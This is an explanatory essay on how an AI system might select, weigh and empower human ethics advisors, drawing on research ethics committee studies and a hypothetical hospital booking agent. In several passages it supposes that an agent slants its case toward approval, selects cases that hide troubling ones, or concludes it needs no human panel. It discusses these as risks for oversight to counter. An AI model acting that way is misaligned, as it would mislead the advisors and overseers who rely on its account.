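# How an advanced AI should choose and weigh its human ethics advisors

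## Ethics boards and the kinds of advice an AI might seek

An AI system that makes decisions about people will sometimes face an ethical question that its instructions don't answer, such as who should bear a burden or how much risk is acceptable. The system or its developer (the company or institution that builds or runs it) can put the question to a panel, a group of people who give ethical advice. Somebody has to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, how to combine the answers into one opinion, and what to do if the panel objects.

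No study has tested a panel of advisors that an AI system chose. The closest evidence comes from ethics boards, the committees that review research on people or animals before it can start. These boards have judged other people's plans for decades, and researchers have studied how they do it. Any lesson for AI is an inference that holds only as far as the two settings are similar.

### How an ethics board works

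The United States began to require ethics boards in 1974, after a scandal described in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began studying how syphilis develops. The study enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the infected men until the Associated Press reported on their mistreatment in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act, which required any institution applying for federal health department money for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up a board to review that research and its risks. The country now has about 2,300 of these boards, which are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics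 committees (RECs) in Britain.

England is a convenient example because one public body, the Health Research Authority (HRA), coordinates the research ethics committees and publishes their rules. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, counted 67 committees with up to 18 members each; the HRA now reports 64. The members are volunteers. Some are experts, such as doctors, other health professionals and statisticians, and others are lay members. The HRA's *Information for potential Research Ethics Committee Members* defines lay members as people who are not registered health professionals and whose main professional interest is outside clinical research, and it reserves at least a third of the seats for them. According to the HRA's *People like you review health and social care research studies*, the committees have more than 900 members, over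 280 of them lay, and lay members hold about a third of the chair and vice-chair posts.

The committee judges a study's written plan, called the protocol. It also receives an application form and the documents that participants will see, including the information sheet and consent form. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), members ask whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks and inconveniences, and how the researchers will obtain informed consent and protect participants' interests. The HRA also gives committees ten headings to work through, including the scientific value of the study, fair recruitment and the suitability of the applicants. In practice, members comment on both serious and minor matters. When the HRA sent several committees a proposed study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share their parents' bed, members commented on the safety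 of the box, the use of shopping vouchers as incentives, and typing errors in the information sheet.

A committee meets once a month and considers about six studies in four hours, or about forty minutes each. The research team is invited to attend, and members can question them. Afterwards, an HRA employee writes up the minutes and uses them to write a letter to the researchers listing the points they must address.

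The letter gives one of three opinions. A favourable opinion lets the study begin if any other regulators have also agreed. An unfavourable opinion stops it. A provisional opinion, which Trace and Kolstoe describe as the most common, asks for changes or answers before the committee will decide. Since 28 April 2026 the Health Research Authority has set a timetable for studies other than medicine trials. The committee has 30 days from a valid application to give its first answer. If it asks for more information, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the study) has 60 days to reply, and the committee then has 10 days to reach a final opinion. A sponsor that does not reply and gets no extension receives an unfavourable opinion. Sponsors can appeal within 28 days against an unfavourable opinion given on ethical grounds. The current rules also let a committee attach conditions to a favourable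 opinion.

Most of a board's work is sending plans back for revision. A panel that could only approve or reject an AI system's plans would lose this function, which may well be the most useful one. Boards are also fallible, since different committees have reached different verdicts on the same protocol.

### Who asks, and for what

People already give AI developers ethical advice, but the arrangements differ a good deal from one another and from an ethics board. A developer may convene a standing council to advise on its products, or gather people's judgments to write or train the rules a model follows. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act as well as answer, may also ask people for advice during its work.

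OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) is a standing council that began in October 2025. It started with eight members, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. The council meets repeatedly with OpenAI staff to discuss subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations.

Consultations about a model's rules have involved many more people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them using a "constitution", a long document that describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Much of the discussion concerned how good character forms and how it holds up under pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that religious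 leaders had also met representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI at a round table in New York. One participant in the consultations, the technology ethicist Green of Santa Clara University, said in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that Anthropic sought outside advice because it had realised its power was outstripping its "in-house wisdom". The effect on Claude is less clear. Anthropic calls the work early and says it hopes the conversations will inform the constitution, the values it trains and the behaviours it tests.

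OpenAI used a more structured process for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses by the Spec's principles, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned those disagreements into proposed amendments, as did a reasoning model in a parallel version of the process. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

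OpenAI used the participants' responses in that exercise as evidence and made the decisions itself. It acknowledges that it never checked the final wording with them, so it may have misread what they wanted. Members of an ethics board, by contrast, see the whole proposal and give a verdict on it.

An agent that seeks ethical advice while it works is much harder to find. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% it was collecting test results or diagnostic information. It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for passwords or other access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). None of these categories is described as ethical. Some requests for approval could still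 have involved ethical concerns, since the categories are broad and Claude itself sorted the cases. Programming is also unlikely to raise many moral dilemmas.

Training and theory both address when an AI should stop to consult a person. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing when only the user can settle a question of preference or intent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a mathematical study from October 2026, considers several agents that share one busy person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can search for or request. Once an agent has finished its other work, the best policy uses two thresholds in the number of failed searches to decide whether it should search again or interrupt the person. That is a sensible way to treat a missing fact, but it fits an ethical question poorly, because a second person may give a different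 answer without either person being mistaken.

Two other projects come closer. After a conversation with scholars about mentors who serve as an outside conscience, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. The tool did not consult a human. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and versions with the tool built into their decision process misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a system for allocating humanitarian aid that may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. Its human reviewer can veto a decision and ask for the reasons behind it. A single reviewer can overrule the system this way, so no one has to reconcile conflicting advice.

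### How far the comparison holds

The experience of ethics boards is most relevant when someone brings a specific proposal to a group and needs an answer, for example when an agent or a developer wants to adopt a particular rule. It is less relevant to a standing council, and barely relevant to a survey about model behaviour.

Where there is such a proposal, a panel advising an AI would closely resemble an ethics board. A board knows a study mainly through its documents, and a panel would know an agent's plan mainly through a written case. A written case has the advantage that it can go to several panels, so an outsider can compare their answers. But the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* states that committees take the information they receive on trust and do not investigate whether it is true. Omissions in the agent's case could mislead a panel that worked the same way.

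Boards also mix specialists with lay people, and anyone who assembles a panel for an AI system must likewise decide whom to include. Applicants want approval, because researchers' careers and grants depend on it and developers have products to release. An agent trained to complete tasks may also present its case in a way that favours approval, whatever its inner states, if any, because an objection from the panel could stop it from finishing the task. A panel should therefore expect the case it reads to argue for approval.

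The differences matter at least as much. An English committee has legal and institutional force, so a project that needs its review cannot start without a favourable opinion. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to consult people and kept the power to decide what to do with the answers. *AllotNet* notes that the European Union's AI Act classes the systems public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential assistance as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them. That requirement does not give an ethics panel a veto.

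Boards also work from settled rules, including statutes, standard procedures and the HRA's ten headings. Some scholars think boards should simply apply such codes consistently. Trace and Kolstoe disagree because new kinds of research keep raising problems that existing codes don't cover. Such problems would probably make up a larger share of an AI panel's work. If committees with a common rulebook can split over one protocol, panels without a rulebook will probably split at least as often.

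A research ethics committee includes people trained to find the flaws in a study. But an AI system may know more about its proposal than any of its reviewers, write more persuasively than a human applicant, and anticipate the reviewers' objections. Evidence about committees that review human researchers is little help in predicting how a panel would cope with such an applicant.

An ethics committee that meets monthly is also too slow to review an agent's actions one at a time. UK committees handle around 6,000 applications a year and take a little under 40 days on average, according to the Health Research Authority, while even the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes at the start of 2026. A committee could instead review a policy that the agent will apply thousands of times, which seems the more promising use for this type of panel.

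### A hospital booking case

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent books appointments for a hospital's outpatient clinics. It can estimate from past records which patients are likely to miss an appointment. A missed appointment wastes a clinician's time and a slot that someone else could have used, which is especially frustrating when the slot was popular. The agent proposes to give the less convenient slots to patients who are likely to miss them and keep the better ones for patients who are likely to come. Before changing anything, it asks a panel of nine people whether the policy is acceptable.

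Giving worse slots to patients who are predicted to miss appointments would waste fewer of the popular slots and make it easier for reliable patients to get one. But people miss appointments for many reasons, such as being unable to get time off work, looking after a relative, having no early enough bus, or being too ill to travel. A worse slot could make it harder for these patients to attend. They would then miss more appointments, which would seem to confirm the agent's prediction. A patient who missed two appointments through bad luck would also have to wait behind others because of what people with similar records tend to do.

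The hospital could measure how accurate the predictions are and whether the new slots change attendance, but better data would not settle whether it is fair to place the burden on these patients.

A favourable verdict would let the agent start using the policy, and an unfavourable one would leave the present system in place. In a provisional verdict, the nine members might ask the agent to try reminders and help with transport first, to exempt patients whose illness makes travel difficult, or to run the policy in a single clinic for three months and report back. They would have only the agent's own account of its predictions to go on, and no law would oblige the hospital to follow their decision.

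## Deciding what the advisors are for

The agent in the hospital example plans to consult nine people about its booking policy. Whether they should be ethicists, patients or managers depends on what the agent wants from them. It might want to find out whether the policy is right, to give the people who would live with the policy a say in it, or to get permission from somebody entitled to approve it.

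### Three purposes and three panels

If the advisors are there to help find the right answer, the agent should choose them for their competence. It would need a booking clerk or clinic nurse who knows why patients miss appointments, someone who understands how a prediction can cause what it predicts, and someone practised in arguments about fairness. None of them has to be a patient at the hospital, and three well-chosen people might do better than nine. If they disagree, at least one of them has probably overlooked something, and the agent should try to find out what.

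To represent the people affected, the agent should choose advisors for their standing, a legal term for the connection to a case that entitles someone to take part in it. Patients who have missed appointments have standing here, as do the relatives who bring them and the reliable patients who would get better slots. They don't have to be good at ethics. When a patient who would gain a slot disagrees with one who would lose it, their interests conflict, so neither is necessarily mistaken. Extra members are more useful here than on an expert panel because each may describe circumstances that nobody else has mentioned.

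Permission has to come from someone with legitimate authority over the booking system. Nine excellent ethicists can't approve the policy on the hospital's behalf. A patient can accept a worse slot for herself, but not for several thousand other patients. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) recommends that healthcare organisations set up a committee to oversee all their AI projects, screen proposed uses and write policy on data. If the hospital has given such a committee the power to refuse, the agent should ask it for permission. The committee's approval could be unwise, but it would be valid even if the committee knew less about fairness than the ethicists and less about bus timetables than the patients.

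An English research ethics committee does some of all three jobs, and the rules give it authority regardless of its mix of members. A panel assembled by an AI system has no such authority. Problems will probably arise if a developer asks the panel for one thing and uses the answer for another. For example, the developer might consult ethicists and then announce that the public agrees, or poll patients and treat the majority view as proof that the policy is fair.

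AI ethics researchers face a similar confusion. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values and allows for uncertainty about the facts, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. They write that AI alignment work tends to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly, to handle both the variety of people's values and uncertainty about what is right. The hospital could avoid the problem by dividing the work. Patients would describe what they would lose under the policy, a few specialists would look for flaws, and the governance committee would consider both sets of answers and decide.

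### Whether some people judge ethical questions better

Choosing advisors for competence makes sense only if some people judge ethical questions better than others. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually by asking whether philosophers are better judges than other people.

Singer (1972) argued in *Moral Experts* that people who know moral concepts and arguments well, and have ample time, will reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than people who don't. A good person could simply live by their society's moral code if it were perfect and undisputed, but real codes leave conflicts. For example, someone overpaid by a wealthy man may have to choose between honesty, which means telling him, and charity, which might mean giving the money to famine relief. To settle such a question, a person has to gather information, pick out what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral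 position and guard against bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat needs to know how far animals can suffer and how farms treat them, and has to allow for the bias of liking meat.

He was arguing against some of the best-known British philosophers of the previous generation. He described their views more fully in a later lecture, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015). A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so can't be true or false, which leaves philosophers to analyse them without recommending any. C. D. Broad thought that ethical theory helps people act rightly about as much as the mathematics of a golf ball's flight helps them play golf.

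Yet Broad's own work shows that a trained advisor can help a panel by noticing that it has the wrong question, even without answering that question. In 1940, tribunals in England were deciding who could refuse military service on grounds of conscience. Broad argued that nobody could reliably judge whether another person was acting from conscience, so the tribunals couldn't do their job properly.

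The difference between a soundly based conclusion and a correct one is important here. Much of Singer's own work involves showing people that their beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive pair of shoes, but don't condemn those who fail to spend a similar sum on saving a child in a poor country. Singer admits that people can restore consistency by giving up either belief, including the belief that they must save the drowning child. In the hospital, an expert might point out that the managers would never rank patients by income, yet are about to rank them by an attendance record that partly depends on income. The managers would then have to change one policy or find a relevant difference between the two cases, but the expert wouldn't have shown which they should do.

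Sceptics also point out that there is no agreed test of an advisor's success. People can't check a verdict about fairness the way they can check a forecast against the weather. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, suggest measuring how often advisors answer moral questions correctly, or whether people who took their advice now lead better moral lives. Either method requires someone to know the right answers already.

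They also mention a more promising case, in which a man often reacts to events in a way that he himself thinks wrong a couple of days later, while a friend reacts from the start as the man will once he has calmed down. The man has good reason to listen to the friend, and he can see this without any outside standard. But the friend's record shows only an ability to anticipate the man's calmer judgement, and if that judgement is also mistaken, the friend will be wrong too.

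A panel's reasoning is easier to test. Singer notes that teachers of practical ethics don't mark essays by whether they agree with their conclusions. They can recognise a missing fact or a bad inference even in an essay they agree with. This is a real standard, though two essays with opposite conclusions can both earn top marks.

Disagreement among philosophers is weaker evidence against their moral expertise than it first appears. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that philosophers with different theories often reach the same conclusion, that some of their disputes are really about facts, and that patients handle disagreement between doctors by consulting more than one. Even Archard, who argues in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011) that philosophers lack this expertise, rejects the arguments from disagreement and from the difficulty of identifying experts.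 According to Rodríguez-López and Rueda, his side of the debate argues that ordinary people already have the basic maxims and judgement that moral life requires.

Most philosophers disagree with Archard. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. Philosophers have an obvious interest in that answer. They also disagree about what the expertise consists of, which makes it harder to recruit advisors who have it.

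Another objection is that, even if everyone could identify the experts, a person who gives up meat only because an expert said so may be doing the right thing without understanding why it is right or being able to justify it to anyone else. Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer that acting rightly matters too, not only understanding. Someone who has no time to think, or who has good reason to distrust their own judgement, may be wise to defer, and can make that choice freely. They also define a moral expert as someone who can explain the reasons for a course of action, so a person who follows good advice will often understand it.

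There is a strong case that some people are better than others at finding relevant facts, noticing contradictions and allowing for their own interests. The evidence that their final verdicts should settle a question is much weaker. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) defends a similarly limited role, in which philosophers help others make better-informed choices and people may still disagree about how to weigh the pros and cons.

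### What the dispute means for an AI taking advice

If Singer is right, an AI system should put its question to a few competent people, give them the facts, and treat their conclusions as evidence about the answer. It should also give them more than the forty minutes or so that an English committee spends on a study, which isn't much time for a new kind of problem.

However, an advanced AI system may meet Singer's conditions better than its advisors do, since it may know the arguments better and can gather information faster. Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that some AI systems could themselves count as moral experts. Their example is a proposed chatbot that would question people about their reasoning without telling them what to do. If competence were the only reason to consult advisors, an advanced AI might eventually conclude that it didn't need a human panel.

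The best reason to resist that conclusion is that the agent may be biased. Training that rewards it for finishing tasks may tilt its judgement towards approval, and it can't rule this out by reasoning harder with the same judgement. Outside advisors are biased too, but probably in different ways. People can also represent those affected, or give permission, without being better at ethics than the machine. The booking agent is not one of the patients and can't grant itself the hospital's permission, however good it becomes.

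If the sceptics are right, an ethicist's verdict deserves no special weight, and the agent should choose its advisors for standing or authority. It could still use ethicists to clarify the question.

Deferring to verdicts without knowing the reasons for them also creates a practical problem for an AI. Suppose the panel tells the booking agent to exempt patients whose illness makes travel difficult, and gives no reason. A man then misses two appointments because his wife is ill and he can't leave her. The agent can't tell whether the exemption covers him. If the panel had explained that patients shouldn't lose out for things beyond their control, the agent could have worked it out. The agent should therefore ask for reasons along with verdicts, whoever is right about moral expertise.

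### The choices that come before any vote

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that society has no single combined view for an AI to follow. The result depends on three prior ethical decisions, each with large effects: who has standing, how to measure their views, and how to combine them. A developer who asked everybody in order to avoid the argument about expertise would still have to make these decisions.

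Standing is the question of whose views count. In Baum's example, a self-driving car learns how to drive from its passengers. It may learn to go fast, which suits them but exposes everyone else to more pollution. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections routinely exclude them. Future generations can't speak for themselves, so somebody has to decide whether to appoint a representative for them.

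How views are measured matters because people don't hold one consistent set of them. An environmentalist may drive fast but believe that people should drive slowly, so a car that learned from her behavior would go faster than one that asked for her views. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. The annual discount rates ranged from minus 6%, at which later benefits count for slightly more than present ones, to infinity, at which later benefits count for nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in method.

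A developer can choose how to combine people's views without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence. Few people would have chosen to weight views that way deliberately, and the most active users taught Tay obscenities.

The booking policy raises all three problems. If the hospital recruits its patient members in the waiting room, it will leave out many of the people who miss appointments. Patients may answer differently if asked whether reliable people deserve better slots than if asked whether a sick person should wait longer for having been sick. And if the hospital counts every patient equally, those who usually attend will probably outvote those who don't, even though the second group has more to lose.

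Baum argues that developers can't hand these decisions to the process itself, because somebody must first set up the process. A vote on who should have a vote needs an electorate, and in the United States men first voted to let women vote. Leaving the decisions to an AI doesn't help, because how it decides depends on how its designers built it. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum adds that designers can exploit these choices by giving standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions, or grouping people so that one side wins. Nobody can use society's combined view to judge which of these moves are unfair, because the moves help determine that view.

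Baum has shown that a developer can't be neutral, but accepts that consultation can reduce how far designers impose their own views. A hospital that reserves three seats for patients who have missed appointments has made an ethical choice, but a smaller one than approving the policy without consultation, and one that outsiders can easily see and criticise.

### Whether a panel could choose its own successors

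If the developer picked only the first panel and each panel elected the next, the argument goes, the developer's choice would matter less over time.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company that keeps appointing members can gradually change a panel's direction, so a panel that fills its own vacancies is more independent of the developer. But self-election doesn't ensure fair representation. If the hospital's first nine members include nobody who misses appointments, they may well choose successors like themselves. The omission could then last longer than if the hospital had kept control and someone had complained.

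Members also have reasons to vote strategically. Barbera, Maschler and Shalev modelled societies that elect their own new members, who then vote in later elections. Members may therefore delay an attractive candidate who would later vote against them, or admit a poor one early because they need the vote. The model shows that self-election can favour a less competent candidate even when every member recognises the better one. It assumes rational members and simple rules, so it can't show how often members of real panels would vote this way.

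Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of this kind, although it helps choose the company's directors and is not an ethics panel. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors. They have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic now says new trustees are selected "in consultation with" the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by a LessWrong user called loops, says that the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors in October 2026 and that the trust agreement isn't public.

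At the start, large enough majorities of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, a safeguard the company justified by calling the arrangement an experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Electing their own members therefore gives the trustees control over who joins them, but only within limits that other people set and can change. An ethics panel that chose its own members would be in the same position unless its developer gave up the power to change those limits. Even then, someone else would have made Baum's three choices at the start.

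### Setting the panel's remit

Once the developer knows what the panel is for, it has to decide what the panel may do. Schuett and colleagues consider the roles a standing panel could have at an AI company. It might advise the directors, oversee the release of models, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. They rely on argument and the experience of a few companies to judge these options, since nobody has measured the effects.

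Whether advisors should have a veto depends largely on their purpose. A panel meant to give permission needs one, because it can't give permission if it can't refuse. Advisors chosen for their competence can do without one, because most of their value lies in their reasons, and a veto would give them power over the outcome based on a disputed claim to expertise. The choice is harder for advisors who represent the people affected. If patients could only advise, the hospital could ignore them just when their interests diverge from its own, but giving every affected group a veto might block any change. A reasonable compromise would let patient members send the policy back once, and require the hospital to answer their objections in writing before going ahead.

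Few advisory panels have a real veto. Schuett and colleagues explain that a company can sign a contract making an outside panel's decisions binding. If the company ignores a decision, the panel can't force it to comply, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. Making decisions binding is close to impossible for a panel inside the company. When they wrote in 2023, only Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, could bind its company. They expect binding panels to be more effective and expect many companies to refuse them for that reason.

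More recent evidence suggests that AI companies usually make the final decisions themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies. OpenAI's policy lets its board of directors reverse management's decisions, but only Anthropic had a clear oversight body in addition to its directors. Ten of the 12 companies scored zero for having such a body.

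A veto can also make other people careless. Schuett and colleagues warn that if a company's staff rely on the panel to assess risks, they may assess them less thoroughly themselves. An AI agent could do the same if its developer trained it to treat approval as sufficient.

The developer must also decide whether the advisors will advise on single cases or on general policy. Schuett and colleagues would let a panel do either. For example, it could define what one of the company's principles means or decide whether a project violates it. At the drug company AstraZeneca, one board reviews high-risk uses of AI, while a separate advisory service gives staff ethical guidance and helps them apply the company's principles, according to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024).

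The booking agent's panel would deal mainly with general policy, but people often discover what they think of a rule when they see how it affects someone. So the nine members could approve the policy in outline and then look at twenty real bookings each month. The agent shouldn't pick the twenty, because it could leave out the troubling ones, with or without anything like intent. Meta's Oversight Board has its own committee to set the criteria for choosing cases.

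Publication matters most for a panel without a veto, because public criticism is one of the few ways it can put pressure on the company. Members can also resign, as nine of the 11 members of a panel at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-armed drones without consulting them. Published reasons also let outsiders judge the quality of the panel's thinking, which is very useful when nobody can check whether its verdicts are correct.

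Some things should stay private. Details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it, and a patient may not want to explain in public that she missed her appointments because of depression. Axon's panel published annual reports, while Meta's Oversight Board keeps its minutes private but has sometimes let reporters into its meetings. The hospital could publish the policy, the panel's verdict and reasons, and its own reply, but keep the patients' personal accounts confidential.

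## How often ethics boards disagree about the same case

Suppose the nine advisors approve the booking policy. The hospital would want to know whether another nine people, recruited the same way, would have approved it too. If they might easily have refused, the approval reflects who the advisors were more than the merits of the policy. Researchers have tested ethics boards this way by sending several boards the same study and comparing their verdicts.

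For a long time, most evidence of disagreement between boards came from researchers' complaints. By 2007, researchers in Europe and the United States had published 26 articles about boards that treated the same study differently. All 26 described boards asking for different changes or explanations, for example about consent, recruitment or scientific design, but only five described some boards approving a study that others rejected. The articles were mostly anecdotes from people trying to get a study started, and researchers whose applications go smoothly have little reason to write about them. The articles therefore give a good picture of what boards disagree about but can't reliably show how often.

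### Eighteen applications and three committees

To measure how often boards disagree, someone has to choose the applications in advance, and the boards shouldn't know which ones are part of the test. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, came close to doing this with the three committees that covered Leicestershire, Northamptonshire and Rutland in the English Midlands. Over a year from February 2004, a committee administrator picked 18 real applications. Some studies would change patients' care, while others only measured something or used qualitative methods. The applicants included beginners and experienced researchers.

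All three committees reviewed every application. One acted as the lead, and the applicant received only the lead's letter. The other two got the application as an unlabelled dummy among that month's ordinary work. Members had agreed to take part and may sometimes have guessed which application was the dummy.

The three committees gave the same verdict on 11 of the 18 applications. On another six, two of the three agreed. One committee refused the remaining application, one asked for changes, and one ruled that it fell outside the committees' remit. Most verdicts were provisional, and a committee approved an application at first reading only once.

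Committees that nearly always answer "provisional" will often agree even if they ignore the case, so some of the 11 agreements out of 18 could be due to chance. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means that the committees agreed as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed.

The calculation uses pairs of committees. Three committees make three pairs for each application, so 18 applications make 54 pairs. Angell and colleagues counted the one favourable verdict as provisional, which adds one application to the unanimous group.

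| Verdicts on an application | Applications | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| All three provisional | 11 | 33 |
| All three unfavourable | 1 | 3 |
| Two the same, one different | 5 | 5 |
| All different | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 41 of 54 |

The observed agreement is 41/54, or 0.76. Of the 54 verdicts, 43 were provisional, nine were unfavourable and two were "outside remit". If two committees chose verdicts at random and independently in these proportions, the chance that both would choose provisional is (43/54)², or 0.634. The chance is (9/54)², or 0.028, for unfavourable and (2/54)², or 0.001, for "outside remit". These add up to 0.66, so the two committees would agree by chance about two times in three.

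Kappa divides the agreement beyond luck by the most that was possible beyond luck:

kappa = (0.76 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.29

The committees agreed three-quarters of the time, but chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. They achieved a little over a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the committees may agree no more than they would by chance, or they may agree rather well. Angell and colleagues describe the agreement as "slight" and probably better than chance. They also warn that kappa is difficult to interpret when so many verdicts fall into one category, because a few unusual cases then determine the result.

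Those unusual cases matter most to an applicant. The committees gave nine unfavourable verdicts across six applications, and only one application was refused by all three committees. For each of the other five, at least one committee in the same region was willing to let the researchers revise the study. When one committee refused an application, each of the other two also refused it 44% of the time, compared with 17% of verdicts overall. So the committees seem to have been reacting to something in the applications, but not reliably enough for an applicant to predict the outcome.

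Nor was the difference simply between strict and lenient committees. One committee gave five of the nine refusals and also the only outright approval.

### What a provisional verdict can hide

Two committees that both answer "provisional" may want quite different changes. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?*, a 2007 follow-up, compared the 54 letters that the three committees wrote about the 18 applications. The committees raised problems with informed consent most often, followed by the scientific design and the care of participants. But they varied in the problems they found and the remedies they recommended. The kappa calculation therefore counts some committees as agreeing when they would have asked the researchers for different changes.

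The Health Research Authority's shared-review exercises show the reasons in more detail. The authority takes a real application that already has a final opinion, sends it to a group of committees and collects their minutes. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurring urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one, so two committees picked at random would have agreed only 49% of the time. In the other, 20 committees read the proposal for newborns' sleep boxes. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one, so a random pair would have agreed 61% of the time.

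The committees that refused the sleep box study were concerned about safety or about including vulnerable mothers. For the herbal medicine trial, Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why some committees refused and others asked for changes.

Trace and Kolstoe sorted the 15 committees' 315 comments on the herbal trial into 130 themes. At least half the committees raised the same eight themes. The other 122 each came from fewer than half, some from only one committee. The committees reviewing the sleep boxes made 530 comments on 87 themes, and at least half of them raised the same 14. Twelve of the 20 committees commented on typing errors, grammar and layout, and ten commented on the scientific justification for the study.

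Trace and Kolstoe turned this into a consistency score, the share of a committee's themes that at least half of the committees raised. For example, two of the committees that reviewed the herbal trial each raised 35 themes, five of them common, so each scored 5/35, or 0.14. The average was 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for a third case, a trial in premature babies. So roughly two thirds to three quarters of a typical committee's themes were ones that most committees didn't raise.

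The score is crude. A committee can score well by making only a few obvious comments, and the highest scorer, at 0.60, raised just ten themes. A committee's score drops if it is the only one to notice a real danger. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the comments. I think the low averages are good evidence that committees notice different things, but they provide no evidence about which committees were right.

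The exercises were also artificial. The committees knew that the authority was comparing them, and Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some overcompensated while others had oddly little to say. The committees also couldn't question the researchers. In a real review, the researchers' explanation may satisfy a committee, so the final verdicts might have been closer.

### What happened when the researchers replied

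The WHEAT trial, in premature babies, allowed for replies. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, wanted to compare stopping these babies' milk for about 12 hours when they have a blood transfusion with continuing to feed them. British units differ on this because nobody knows which is safer. With the Health Research Authority's help, the team sent the same application to 12 committees whose members didn't know it was going anywhere else.

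The researchers expected some features of the application to be contentious. In particular, a baby would join the trial unless the parents opted out, and the information sheet suggested that care outside the trial might be riskier. The researchers standardised their written replies. They defended these features but gave way on most other requests.

At first the committees looked almost unanimous. Eleven of the 12 asked for written replies and one refused the trial outright. After reading the replies, nine approved the trial and two more refused it, making the final count nine to three. The chance that two randomly chosen committees agreed, calculated as before, fell from 83% to 59%. A provisional opinion had let the committees put off deciding whether opting out is a valid form of consent, and they disagreed once they had to decide.

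The replies did settle other matters. Ten committees had objected to the passage about benefits, and all those that continued the correspondence accepted milder wording. One committee had said the opt-out arrangement did not seem ethical but accepted it after seeing more evidence for its use in this setting.

All three committees that refused objected to the opt-out approach. One called it "recruitment without consent". Another accepted that it could be justified in some studies but not in this one. The researchers had attended meetings of two of the committees and spoken to the third by telephone, so a lack of contact doesn't explain the refusals.

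WHEAT is the most realistic of these tests, but it used only one application, which had a feature likely to divide people. Only 27 of the 88 committees the authority approached agreed to take part. Gale and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other patients or to trials of less familiar treatments.

If two panels both tell the booking agent that they have questions, it shouldn't report that they agree. It would have to answer the questions, wait for the final verdicts and compare their conditions. One panel might want an exemption for ill patients, while the other wants the agent to stop using attendance records altogether.

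### Animal research and verdicts no better than chance

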